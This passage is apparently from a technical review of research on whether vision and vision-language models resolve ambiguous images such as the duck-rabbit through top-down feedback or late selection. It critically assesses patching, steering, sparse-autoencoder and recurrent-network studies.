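To trace how the model used the cue, Takatsuki and colleagues replaced activations in runs with "It starts with 'd'" with those from runs with "It starts with 'x'". The replacement had the largest effect at the cue's letter token in earlier layers and at the final token in later layers. The information moved between these tokens mainly over layers 15 to 20.

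The cue therefore reaches the final token just before most of the evidence from the image does. It could in principle direct the final token towards the duck patches, and this is what Takatsuki and colleagues had expected. To test it, they gave the text tokens in the "d" run the queries from the "x" run, but only for comparing themselves with image tokens. Let $D$ be the final difference between the duck and rabbit scores. The share of the cue's effect that depends on these queries is then

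$$\frac{D_{\text{d}} - D_{\text{d, queries from x}}}{D_{\text{d}} - D_{\text{x}}}$$

Only about 3% of the cue's total effect on the difference came from a different reading of the image. Takatsuki and colleagues could run this test on only three of the five models because their code was incompatible with the attention design of the other two.

This is fairly strong evidence against selective reading of the image, at least for cues like these. It doesn't show whether later layers, after the final token has collected the visual evidence, use the cue to reinterpret that evidence before choosing a word or simply add to the score for "duck". Both would happen in the last third of the model, so reinterpretation would differ little from late selection in practice.

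The choice of cue is a bigger limitation. All the examples Takatsuki and colleagues give for the patching experiments are spelling cues, and a cue about meaning, such as "It's Easter", might take a different path through the model.

### One object with two possible names

The models nearly always named a single animal in the ambiguous pictures, which raises the question of whether the image tokens somehow represent the whole. Takatsuki and colleagues copied image tokens one at a time from a picture of a duck next to a rabbit into the model's run on the matching ambiguous picture. A few of these tokens made the model more likely to answer "2" when asked how many objects there were. The same tokens made it more likely to continue with "and" after naming the first animal instead of ending the sentence.

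Most of these tokens did not decode to "bird" or "rabbit". CLIP may therefore represent the drawing as one object without determining which animal it is. If so, this high-level property would influence the form of the answer without resolving the ambiguity.

A drawing that can show a raven or a bear fits this account. Three of the five models were unsure that it contained a single object, and they gave 43 to 51% of the probability to answers naming both animals. The other two were confident that it contained a single object, and they named only one animal. But in one model, some tokens affected "and" while barely affecting the count, so the number of objects isn't the only factor.

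### Features of both interpretations in CLIP

Agate looked for the two interpretations in CLIP itself, at the layer whose output LLaVA-1.6-7B uses. He did this with a sparse autoencoder, the tool behind the Granny Smith circuit. It turns a patch's vector $h$ into feature activations $z$ and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

$W_e$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned constants, and TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to stand for something recognisable. Agate's dictionary had 65,536 features, with up to 32 active for any patch, and the reconstruction captured 93% of the variance.

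He then collected control pictures that showed only one interpretation, including 26 of ducks and 27 of rabbits. He kept 15 features for each interpretation, chosen from those that best separated the two kinds of picture. He counted a set of features as active for an ambiguous picture if its average activation was above its median on the opposite controls, which for rabbit features were the pictures of ducks.

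| Type of image | Images with both sets active |
|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 of 12 |
| Necker cube | 13 of 14 |
| Young or old woman | 7 of 8 |
| Hidden face | 10 of 15 |
| Face or vase | 7 of 16 |
| Schroeder stairs | 1 of 4 |
| Total | 50 of 69 |

The 72% total is less impressive than it seems because the threshold is low. By the definition of a median, up to half of the ordinary duck pictures would count as having active rabbit features, and nearly all of them should have active duck features. A collection of unambiguous pictures could therefore score close to 50% on this test. The face-vase pictures are not clearly above that level, but the duck-rabbits are, since twelve out of twelve would happen by chance only once in 4,096 tries.

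### Steering towards the other interpretation

Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations during a run. Agate averaged the dictionary vectors of the 15 features for one interpretation to get a vector $v$, then added it to every patch:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

He took the pictures in which both sets of features had been active and generated one caption per picture at each strength $\alpha$, which he varied from 0.5 to 16. He accepted a strength only if it didn't make the captions much less fluent.

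| Pictures and target | No steering | Weakest steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit, towards rabbit | at most 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Hidden face, towards face | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Hidden face, towards background | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Young or old woman, towards young | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Young or old woman, towards old | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

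Agate's headline result is that steering produced rabbit captions for 33% of the duck-rabbits, or four pictures. The weakest steering had already produced two, and with only one caption per picture, a difference of two could easily be chance. For hidden faces, steering towards the background only returned the captions to their unsteered baseline.

More strikingly, steering never produced a caption that called the woman young or old. It did have some effect: at the highest strength, a caption mentioned an exaggerated eyelash and a large hair accessory. Agate concludes that the vision encoder represents both women and that the language model doesn't select either.

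There are simpler explanations. Agate steered the model while it was describing the picture in general, and a caption can describe a woman without mentioning her age. The features may also have separated the control portraits by something other than age, such as hairstyle. Agate cites a finding by Sonia Joseph and colleagues that only about 10 to 15% of features of this kind in CLIP can reliably steer it. Repeating the experiment with the question "Is this a young woman or an old woman?" would show whether the language model can use these features when the answer depends on age.

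The experiment also has no baseline with randomly chosen features, which Agate leaves to later work. Without one, we can't tell whether the two additional rabbit captions came from the rabbit features or from disturbing CLIP in general. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) includes a control of this kind. It identifies attention heads that shift a model between relying on its stored knowledge and relying on the image, then applies the same intervention to 100 randomly selected heads.

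Agate presents the three groups of pictures as examples of three kinds of behaviour, with the young-old pictures as the example of an even split under a forced choice. But by his own earlier count, only the Necker cubes split evenly, and he didn't test steering on those. The study therefore doesn't show whether steering works less well on pictures that split evenly.

### What LLaVA's design settles in advance

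Agate argues that changing the prompt changes which interpretation the language model settles on, but not what the vision encoder represents. This is correct, but no experiment on LLaVA could have shown otherwise, because the encoder never receives the prompt. The prompt also can't change how the language model represents the image tokens if the image comes first. The result is therefore no evidence about whether a network would learn to use text to revise its visual representations if its architecture allowed it.

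Two of the findings favour late selection. Both studies suggest that CLIP passes on evidence for both animals. Its patches exchange information in every layer, so it could have resolved the image to a duck by itself and passed on evidence only for that. The query test also suggests that the language model hardly uses the cue to read the image selectively, though it could have done so.

The CLIP finding has another weakness as evidence about context. A duck-rabbit on a blank background has nothing around it to favour either animal, so even an encoder that used context well would have to leave both interpretations active. Researchers could learn more by drawing the duck-rabbit on a pond and then in front of a burrow, and checking whether the balance of duck and rabbit features in the animal's own patches changes.

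The two studies also overlap, since Agate's model is one of the five that Takatsuki and colleagues used, and all five have the same vision encoder. The behavioural results mostly extended to four models from other families, but one of them, SmolVLM, barely responded to verbal cues. Its strongest spelling cue changed the probability of a rabbit answer by less than 0.01, compared with about 0.1 to 0.4 in the other models. Neither study examined the internals of a model outside the LLaVA family.

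### Models that process the text before the image

Song and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B with the text placed before the image. The vision encoders still process the image without access to the text, but the image tokens can now attend to the text inside the language model. The pictures contained a few coloured shapes, and the questions were of the form "What shape is left of the green circle?"

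Probes could predict from a shape's image tokens whether the question was about that shape. Their accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. To test whether the model uses this information, Song and colleagues averaged the difference between a shape's activations when the question was about it and when it wasn't. They added this vector to one shape's tokens, subtracted it from another's, or did both, depending on the task. In Qwen2.5-VL, this changed the answer in the intended way about 60% of the time when the model had to count shapes, and nearly always in the other two tasks. Random vectors of the same length did consistently worse. Vectors taken from the coloured shapes also worked on 100 photographs.

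The text prompt also affected how strongly the image tokens represented colour and shape. The prompt "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" strengthened shape information more than colour information, and a prompt about colour did the opposite. When two shapes overlapped, asking about the one behind strengthened the information about its colour and shape, even though the prompt named neither.

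Song and colleagues tested whether these changes matter by freezing the tokens of the relevant shape from a chosen layer onwards. The score of the correct answer then fell relative to the score of the corresponding property of another shape in the picture. This shows that later processing of those tokens contributes to the answer. But freezing stops all later changes to the tokens, so it doesn't isolate the effect of strengthening colour and shape. Freezing also gives later layers activations in a form they don't normally receive.

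These results are the best evidence so far that language can change how a trained vision-language model represents part of an image, without any modification to the model's design. However, the red circle was never ambiguous. The model marked it as relevant and strengthened its existing representation, which is more like directing attention to an object than choosing between two interpretations of it.

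The same method would work on the duck-rabbit picture. A researcher could put "It's Easter" before the picture, then replace the image tokens with those from a run without the cue. If rabbit answers became less likely, the cue must have had its effect partly by changing the image tokens.

Such changes to the image tokens don't guarantee a better answer. In one example from Abhinandan and colleagues, the question was whether an adult was chasing a child. When the question came before the image, patches that had decoded to "boy" and "running" instead decoded to "ahead" and "chase", but the model gave the wrong answer. On the NaturalBench benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B got 27.0% of question groups entirely right with the question first and 35.1% with the image first.

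Abhinandan and colleagues then blocked the final token's attention to different parts of the prompt. With the image first, blocking the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and blocking the image had no effect. With the question first, blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points and blocking the question made almost no difference. They conclude that the model makes little direct use of the question when answering if the question comes first. Without any blocking, the model answered fewer than 59% of these yes-or-no questions correctly, so there was little accuracy above chance for blocking to reduce.

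Putting the question both before and after the image solves part of the problem, because the first copy can change the image tokens and the final token can use the second. This raised the score on another benchmark, Winoground, from 31.8% with the image first to 37.5%, but left the NaturalBench score unchanged. The Winoground gain could come from the changed image tokens or from the repetition alone. Putting both copies after the image would distinguish these explanations.

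### Text inside the vision encoder

Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, opened the route that LLaVA lacks. They took DINOv2, kept its weights fixed, and added small attention layers through which image patches can read a text prompt while the encoder is still working. If $Z^{(\ell)}$ holds the patch vectors at layer $\ell$ and $H_t$ holds the vectors for the text, each added layer computes

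$$Z^{(\ell+1)} = Z^{(\ell)} + \tanh(a_\ell)\,\text{CA}(Z^{(\ell)}, H_t)$$

where CA is attention from the patches to the words and $a_\ell$ is a learned number that starts at zero. At the start of training, the network is therefore identical to ordinary DINOv2. The training task was to mark the patches that a phrase refers to, so the network had to use the text to label parts of the image.

For the main test, Ruthardt and colleagues inserted small objects into photographs of familiar scenes, such as a fruit bowl into a kitchen. The network had to find another kitchen with a fruit bowl among many kitchens without one. Ordinary DINOv2 succeeded 44% of the time, and the version with text succeeded 96% of the time when given a description of the object. Naming the wrong object lowered its accuracy by 48 points, so the improvement depended on the words, not only on the additional training.

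A fruit bowl in a kitchen is hard to mistake for something else, even if it is easy to overlook. Giving this network the duck-rabbit image with the word "duck" and then with the word "rabbit" would test more directly whether context resolves ambiguity, because the words could change its patch vectors before any language model produced a name.

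## Controlled comparisons of networks with and without feedback

A researcher who suspects top-down resolution in an ordinary network first has to find the route by which high-level context might affect low-level processing. A built-in feedback connection provides a known route with its own weights, so the researcher can set those weights to zero and measure what changes, as in the interactive activation model without its word-to-letter weights.

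Researchers can remove feedback in two ways. They can train one network with the feedback connection and another without it, which shows whether the connection helps in learning the task. Or they can cut the connection after training, which shows whether that network relies on it. But a network trained without feedback may find a different solution that works just as well, and cutting feedback after training gives the remaining layers activations they never received during training.

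The comparison also has to change nothing else, unlike the one with the Mooney-image transformer, which had a memory as well as feedback.

### Digits hidden under pieces of other digits

Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared four small networks that differ only in their connections. Network B has bottom-up connections only. BL adds lateral connections within each layer, BT adds a top-down connection from the second layer to the first, and BLT has all three kinds. In BLT, the input to a unit in layer $m$ at time step $t$ is

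$$z_{t,m} = w^{\text{up}}_m h_{t,m-1} + w^{\text{lat}}_m h_{t-1,m} + w^{\text{down}}_m h_{t-1,m+1} + b_m$$

where $h$ stands for the activations nearby in the layer indicated, each $w$ is a set of learned weights and $b_m$ is a constant. Leaving out the lateral term gives BT, and leaving out the top-down term gives BL. The networks with loops processed the same still image for four steps.

In one task, the networks had to name a digit covered by 10, 30 or 50 fragments of other digits. A curve in such an image is locally ambiguous because it may belong to the target or to a fragment, so adding up the features of each digit is not a reliable strategy. In another task, the networks had to name three, four or five overlapping digits.

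Networks with more connections have more parameters (learned weights and constants), so Spoerer and colleagues added two larger feedforward networks. B-F has twice as many features per layer, and B-K has 5 by 5 windows instead of 3 by 3. The table also gives the approximate number of multiplications each network performs per image, calculated for this report from the published layer sizes.

| Network | Parameters | Multiplications (millions) | Error, 50 fragments | Error, five digits |
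|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9,898 | 3 | 75.6% | 19.6% |
| B-F | 38,218 | 10 | 68.5% | 16.5% |
| B-K | 26,794 | 7 | 29.6% | 14.0% |
| BT | 19,114 | 18 | 17.0% | 15.8% |
| BL | 28,330 | 46 | 11.1% | 12.3% |
| BLT | 37,546 | 53 | 9.3% | 11.5% |

The number of parameters doesn't explain these results, since B-F has the most and does badly. But the networks with loops compute much more, because they reuse their weights at every step. BLT performs about seven times as many multiplications as B-K. Its longest path from input to readout passes through eight convolutions, compared with two in the feedforward networks.

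Units in the networks with loops also receive input from more of the image. In an image 32 pixels wide, a second-layer unit's receptive field is 8 pixels wide in B, 14 in B-K, and at least 20 by the last step in the three networks with loops. The readout takes each feature's strongest response anywhere in the image, so B works much like a BagNet with 8-pixel patches. Spoerer and colleagues suggest that B-K does better than the other feedforward networks because its larger windows provide some of the benefits of recurrence.

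### What the top-down connection added

The cleanest comparison in this study is between BL and BLT, which differ only in BLT's top-down connection. With 10 or 30 fragments, their error rates did not differ significantly. With 50 fragments, the top-down connection reduced the error from 11.1% to 9.3%. It also added a third more parameters and about 15% more multiplications, so even this modest gain may not be due to the connection being top-down.

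The effect was far larger without lateral connections. Adding the top-down connection to B reduced the error from 75.6% to 17.0%. A top-down connection can therefore do much of what lateral connections do, probably because it also carries information between neighbouring positions, through the layer above. But BT was worse than B-K at naming four or five overlapping digits, even though BT used more than twice as many multiplications.

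The best evidence for a specific benefit of top-down connections comes from handwritten digits with random noise added to every pixel. Spoerer and colleagues had not expected loops to be particularly useful here, but all three networks with loops outperformed the feedforward ones. At the highest noise level, BT had an error of 8.7% and BL 11.5%, although BL has more parameters and does more than twice as much computing. BLT, at 8.9%, was no better than BT. Spoerer and colleagues trained each network only once for these comparisons, so their significance tests show differences between those particular trained networks on the test images, but retraining could change the ranking.

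The "top-down" connections also don't necessarily carry high-level information. In BT and BLT, the feedback comes from the second convolutional layer, and the readout that classifies the digit sends nothing back. The second layer may represent something like the whole digit by the later steps, when its receptive fields have grown, but Spoerer and colleagues did not establish this. They write that they don't know the exact function of the recurrent connections. The connections might fill in hidden parts of the target, suppress the debris, or assign each edge to an object.

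### A deeper network without loops

*Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis* (Ernst, Burwick and Triesch, 2021) repeated the comparison with more varied images and a better control. In each image, two objects partly covered a third, which the network had to name. The objects were handwritten digits, items of clothing, or household objects from a computer-rendered set of 79. The additional control, B-D, is a feedforward network with four layers instead of two. In the digit task, it has exactly as many parameters as BL.

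| Error rate, single-view images | B-K | B-D | BT | BL | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, target anywhere | 42.9% | 33.8% | 31.5% | 25.2% | 24.5% |
| Digits, target centred | 30.5% | 16.0% | 19.9% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Clothes, target anywhere | 51.4% | 40.8% | 41.2% | 36.2% | 35.2% |
| Household objects, target centred | 28.4% | 19.9% | 25.2% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

B-D was better than every network with loops when the target was in the centre, but clearly worse than BL and BLT when it could be anywhere. Ernst and colleagues suggest that B-D exploited a regularity in the centred images, where the same part of the target, usually the upper middle, tends to stay visible. The centred household objects were also easier to classify than one might expect, since a single linear layer applied to the pixels had an error of 25.0%, about the same as BT.

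These results complicate the idea that loops help only by adding computation. B-D needs about 3.4 million multiplications for a digit image, roughly a sixteenth of what BLT needs, yet it won on centred digits. B-D is deeper than B and has receptive fields that cover the whole image, but this wasn't enough when the target could be anywhere. The comparison doesn't show that B-D fell short because it lacked feedback, since BL has no feedback from a later layer and did nearly as well as BLT.

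Ernst and colleagues think the main advantage of loops is weight sharing. A network with a loop applies the same weights at each step, just as a convolutional network applies the same filter at each position, so it can do more processing with a given number of parameters. They considered using the unrolled network as a control, but it would have far more parameters if its layers had separate weights.

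### First guesses and later corrections

A network with loops can be compared with itself, because it receives no recurrent input at the first step. Any difference between its first and last answers for the same image must come from the loops. In one example, BLT first classified a partly covered 2 as a 5, then correctly as a 2. Ernst and colleagues report that the first answer later changed for about a fifth of the test images.

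They also measured the activations just before the output. Over the four steps, the pattern for a covered digit moved closer to the average pattern for uncovered digits of the same class, relative to the patterns for the digits covering it. They also used a class activation map, which shows how much each region of the image supports an answer. Over the same steps, the average pixel on the covered digit increased its share of the map from 0.11% to 0.21%, while the share of the average pixel on the covering digits fell.

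So the loops do revise an interpretation, but these measurements come from the last hidden layer, and the distances use activations averaged over all positions. They don't show whether the first layer came to represent an ambiguous edge more like part of a 2. Ernst and colleagues found the same kind of revision in BL, which has no feedback from the second layer to the first, so a correction over time is not a sign of top-down processing.

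The same is true of hysteresis, in which the interpretation of an ambiguous image depends on what came before it. Ernst and colleagues trained BL, BT and BLT on uncovered digits, then showed them sequences of 40 images in which one digit gradually turned into another, such as a 9 into a 4. When they played a sequence backwards, the networks switched between the digits at a different image. The networks therefore classified some images in the middle as a 9 in one direction and a 4 in the other.

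This is a context effect like the one in the smudged letter example, with earlier images as the context. It was strong even in BL, which has no top-down connections. In the sequences where the network output only the two intended digits, the switching points were 9.4 images apart on average in BL, 8.9 in BT and 5.9 in BLT. Any network that carries its activations over to the next image could show such an effect, and lateral connections are enough to carry them over.

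### A separate input for context

In the networks described so far, context had to come from the image itself or from earlier images. *Learning to combine top-down context and feed-forward representations under ambiguity* (Islah, Etter and colleagues, 2023) uses a network with a separate input for context. The design imitates pyramidal neurons, common cells in the cortex that receive sensory signals mainly on branches near the cell body (basal dendrites) and feedback mainly on more distant branches (apical dendrites).

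To make ambiguous images, they trained a generative network to draw a digit from its label, then gave it a blend of two labels, such as 3 and 8. They kept an image only if a separate classifier gave each of the two digits a probability of 45 to 55%. They did the same with handwritten letters.

The network processes an image in two passes. A pretrained encoder first turns the image into a vector of sensory inputs $b$, from which a fixed linear map $U$ computes a provisional reading. A small trainable network $g$ then receives this reading together with the context $c$, and produces one context signal for each unit:

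$$a = g(c, U\sigma(b)), \qquad h = \sigma(b) \odot (1 + \sigma(a))$$

Here $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors unit by unit. The network recomputes its reading from the modified activations $h$.

Suppose the units for the 3 and the 8 both have a sensory input of 1, and the context sends a signal of 2 to the unit for the 3 and nothing to the unit for the 8. Their activations become 3 and 1. A unit for the 7 with a sensory input of 0 stays at 0 however strong its context signal is, so context can only strengthen readings that the ink already supports.

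Islah and colleagues trained only $g$, using a mix of five kinds of example. They paired ambiguous images with matching or irrelevant context, and clear images with matching, irrelevant or contradictory context. The network therefore had to learn when to use the context as well as how.

| Image and context | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, letters |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, no context | 46.3% | 46.5% |
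| Ambiguous, matching | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| Ambiguous, irrelevant | 46.0% | 47.1% |
| Clear, contradictory | 96.0% | 94.9% |

The low accuracy without context is expected when two answers are about equally likely and only one counts as correct. The last row shows that the network didn't simply repeat the context.

### The units that context amplifies

To find out how the context worked, Islah and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a score back to the units that produced it. They first trained a new readout with 55 categories, for the ten digits and the 45 possible pairs. For each category, they ranked the units by relevance and kept the smallest group that accounted for 95% of the total relevance. A typical group contained about 15% of the units, and the groups for different categories overlapped little.

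For an image halfway between a 3 and an 8, the sensory inputs activated the units for both digits and a group that responded to that particular mixture. When the context favoured the 3, the units for the 3 received the strongest context signals. Clear images with contradictory context produced only weak signals, spread over many units, so the original reading did not change.

Part of this result follows from the formula. Since $1 + \sigma(a)$ is never below 1, the context can amplify units but not suppress them, so it can favour the 3 only by amplifying units that support it.

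Islah and colleagues then set context signals in the trained network to zero, either for the units relevant to the correct digit or for randomly chosen units. Accuracy on ambiguous images fell faster when they cut the signals to the relevant units. This confirms that the network uses these signals, though the comparison is somewhat unequal, because random units mostly receive weak signals and cutting them removes less input. A stricter control would cut signals to random units until the total amount removed was the same.

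### What the separate input leaves open

This network performs top-down resolution in the functional sense, since a representation of a category changes an earlier representation of the image in a way that resolves the ambiguity. But it was trained to do exactly this. For an ambiguous image with matching context, the loss measured the distance between the modified representation and the representation of a clear image of the digit the context indicated.

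The context was also unusually informative because it was a label giving the correct digit, whereas a reader of T_E has to infer that the word is THE. With such a label, late selection would work just as well, since a network could leave the 3 and the 8 tied and then choose the one that matched the label.

In a harder version, the network had to extract the context from two earlier images of digits, although Islah and colleagues had trained its recurrent part specifically to add them. The last digit of the sum indicated the correct reading of the ambiguous image. After a 2 and a 6, for example, the correct reading of an image that mixed a 3 and an 8 was 8. Accuracy on ambiguous images was about 96%.

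The biologically inspired multiplication was not essential either. Adding the context signal to the sensory input gave 99.6% accuracy on ambiguous digits and 99.1% on ambiguous letters, both better than multiplying. Multiplication was one to two percentage points better on clear digits with contradictory context, but for letters the differences were under one point. Withholding the provisional reading from $g$ did more harm. When $g$ received only the label, accuracy on ambiguous images fell to 86.8% for digits and 67.2% for letters, so a useful context signal depended on the provisional reading too.

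### Changing features or discarding answers

Few studies compare feedback directly with late selection. *Mid-Vision Feedback* (Maynord, Dessalene and colleagues, 2023) does so with broad contexts such as "animate" and "inanimate". Its example is a shrew and a kiwi fruit, which can look much alike in a close crop. For each context, the network learns a linear transformation plus a constant, which it applies to the features in a middle layer when that context is expected. During training, an extra loss term pushes the features for different contexts apart, so that strengthening one set disturbs the other less.

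The alternative leaves the features unchanged and filters out any answer that doesn't fit the context. Maynord and colleagues report that changing the features works better. They also argue that it lets the network recognise objects in unexpected places, such as a tree in an office, which a filter would rule out.

This counts against a crude form of late selection. A better form would weight each answer by its probability in the context, as Bayes' rule does, and could still choose the tree if the visual evidence was strong enough. The transformations are also trained with the network, while a filter has no training, so the extra training could explain some of the advantage.

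### A reconstruction that guides the next pass

Ahn, Adeli and Zelinsky (2024), in *The attentive reconstruction of objects facilitates robust object recognition*, built a network that uses its own prediction as context. Their model, ORA, first processes an image and picks the most likely object. A decoder then generates an image of what that object should look like. ORA turns this image into a mask that suppresses features outside the expected shape, then processes the original image again. It repeats this until it is confident enough, up to five times. In one example, ORA first classified a noisy digit as a 5, then correctly classified it as a 3 after masking.

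A second mechanism, between the later layers, weakens the link between a feature and an object if that link makes the reconstruction a worse match for the image.

Ahn and colleagues trained ORA only to classify and reconstruct clean digits, and it used the reconstructions as feedback only when tested. The feedback was therefore not trained to resolve ambiguity, whereas Islah and colleagues trained theirs to do so. On digits with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, ORA had the following accuracy.

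| Encoder | ORA | Same encoder without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 91.8% | 81.9% |
| 2 layers | 88.3% | 88.9% |

ORA did ten points better than the network without feedback when both used the deeper encoder, but had no advantage with the shallow one. Without feedback, the deeper network did worse than the shallow one, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Part of ORA's lead may therefore come from whatever kept it from overfitting, possibly learning to reconstruct digits.

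ORA applies its feedback only at test time, so its other layers never learned to depend on it, and the feedback can be removed after training. Without the mask, ORA's accuracy fell by more than six points. It would still be about four points ahead of the ordinary network with the same encoder, which supports the idea that ORA's training explains part of its advantage. With the deeper encoder, removing the mechanism between the later layers had no significant effect on accuracy, but ORA then needed more passes to reach a confident answer.

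Ahn and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how often the mask corrected a wrong first guess. They report over 90% of such cases in one place and about 6% in another, with a maximum of 40% for fog. If the 6% is a share of all images, it fits the drop in accuracy after the cut.

ORA sometimes joined specks of noise into a line that wasn't there, and so read a 4 as a 9. The ordinary network did not make interpretable errors of this kind. When a network uses a guess about the whole to decide which marks count as parts, it can reinforce a wrong guess, because it keeps the marks that fit. In a forced choice, people tended to judge ORA's errors more plausible for a human than the ordinary network's.

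Ahn and colleagues also tested ORA on corrupted photographs. It did better than an ordinary 50-layer network on several kinds of severe corruption, by up to 35 points with one type of noise. They trained each network only once, and they trained ORA's decoder with outlines of the objects, information that the ordinary network didn't have.

### Measuring the layers after a cut

A drop in accuracy without feedback shows that feedback affected the answer, but not that it changed the representation of a part. O’Reilly, Wyatte and colleagues (2013) tested for such a change in *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*. Their network, LVis, has layers named after areas of the visual cortex, with connections in both directions, and learned 100 categories of rendered objects. They covered parts of the objects with soft grey blobs. At each step, they compared the activity of every layer with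 its final activity for the same object without blobs. They then repeated the comparison with the strength of the top-down connections set to zero.

If the activity of an early layer approaches the pattern it has for the uncovered object only while the top-down connections are working, the later layers must be helping to fill in the missing parts. This measure of early-layer activity is close to the readout $L$ that the mediation test requires. Cutting the top-down connections in LVis leaves the inhibition within each layer in place. O'Reilly and colleagues credit that inhibition with an important part of the network's robustness to covered objects, so robustness alone would not be evidence that the top-down connections help.

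Feedback gave no clear advantage when objects were fully visible. LVis, which has feedback, recognised 92.2% of new objects after combining its answers over several views. A purely feedforward network that O'Reilly and colleagues had adjusted to keep few units active reached 94.6%.

### Larger feedforward networks

*Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against a special role for feedback. The study compared 15 networks with 4.5 million to about 110 million parameters. Some belonged to the B family and others to CORnet, a family modelled on the visual cortex. The recurrent versions had lateral connections, top-down connections or both. For each family, the researchers built a deeper feedforward network with about as many parameters as one of the larger recurrent ones. They also included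 two versions of VGG, a deep feedforward design.

All the networks were trained on ImageNet and then on 32,000 more pictures in eight categories, such as cats, buses and bananas. The test had one condition with intact objects and 16 in which the objects had parts deleted or covered, appeared against cluttered backgrounds, or had some of their spatial structure scrambled.

Maniquet and colleagues first used data from 218 people to check that the pictures were suitable. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a patterned image followed the picture in half of the conditions to interrupt recurrent processing. The patterned image reduced accuracy for the harder kinds of picture but not significantly for the easier ones. If loops help artificial networks as they seem to help people, networks with loops should have an advantage on the harder pictures.

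In Maniquet and colleagues' comparison of 15 networks, those with loops did better than the small feedforward networks they were based on, but about as well as feedforward networks of similar size. Across all 15, accuracy correlated with the number of parameters at 0.69, and at 0.75 for the harder pictures. After accounting for size, the researchers found that loops made no significant difference (an estimated 1.3 percentage points, p = 0.34). VGG16, the largest network and purely feedforward, was about ten points better than the others on average.

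They found no separate roles for lateral and top-down connections either. If top-down connections were especially useful for covered objects, for instance, networks that have them should rank higher on those pictures than on others. In nearly all conditions, the networks ranked in a similar order to their overall ranking. The two exceptions were conditions where pictures were seen through holes in a black cover, and networks with loops had no advantage there.

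Systems with similar accuracy can make different errors, so Maniquet and colleagues also compared which categories the networks and people confused. Among the recurrent networks, the larger ones matched human confusions less well, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and match. The feedforward networks showed no such trend.

### How far the size explanation goes

With 15 networks, a small benefit of loops would be hard to detect, and VGG16 has a large influence on any correlation with size. The deeper controls also have more parameters because they have more layers, so the effects of depth and number of parameters can't be separated.

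Taking computing time into account doesn't strengthen the case for loops. The recurrent networks ran for five steps, reusing most of their weights each time, so they could do more computation than a feedforward network with the same number of parameters. Maniquet and colleagues note that loops look better when networks are compared by number of units instead of parameters, since loops allow more processing with the same number of units. This supports using loops to get depth with fewer units, but it doesn't support the claim that feedback resolves ambiguity in a different way.

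A more serious reservation is that Maniquet and colleagues trained their networks on ordinary pictures and introduced the covers, deletions and scrambling only in the test. Training may therefore have taught the top-down connections little about ambiguous parts. Spoerer and colleagues and Ernst and colleagues trained their networks on covered digits and objects, so the loops could learn to deal with covers. Maniquet and colleagues suggest training on images that specifically require recurrence to bring out differences between the designs.

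Isolating the effect of feedback would require keeping both the number of parameters and the amount of computation fixed, which is difficult with ordinary feedforward controls. One option is to replace the connection from the second layer to the first with an equally large one that starts and ends in the first layer, and run both networks for the same number of steps. Comparing BL with BT comes close to this, but BL has twice as many recurrent weights and does more computation. Another option is to leave the trained network intact and feed it the top-down signal from a different image, which changes the content of the feedback but not the number of operations.

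### From built-in feedback to ordinary networks

In networks with explicit feedback, the feedback can resolve an ambiguity by changing earlier features, and training can find weights that do this. Feedback can also cause errors, as when ORA completes a digit that isn't there. We can't infer from these results whether a standard network does the same with its forward connections.

A feedforward network that matches one with feedback need not have learned an unrolled version of the same loop, because two networks can be almost equally good at one task and still handle ambiguous parts very differently. Spoerer and colleagues trained networks on digits under 50 fragments of debris, then tested them on clean digits. The feedforward network B-K had an error of 0.3%, slightly better than the 0.6% of BLT, which has feedback, but B-K's error under debris was three times as high as BLT's.

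Ernst and colleagues are also unsure whether B-D's additional layers approximate the loops of the other networks or whether it found a shortcut in the centred images. Accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities, but the measurement they made across time steps could be repeated across layers. If the activations for a partly covered 2 moved closer to those for a clear 2 with each layer, B-D would at least share the gradual revision seen in BLT. Showing that the whole digit drives this revision would still require swapping the high-level representation.

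The training goals also differ. Islah and colleagues specified what the revised representation should be. Spoerer and colleagues corrected their networks at every time step, which rewarded the networks for reaching the correct answer early and keeping it. A standard classifier receives a correction only for its final answer.
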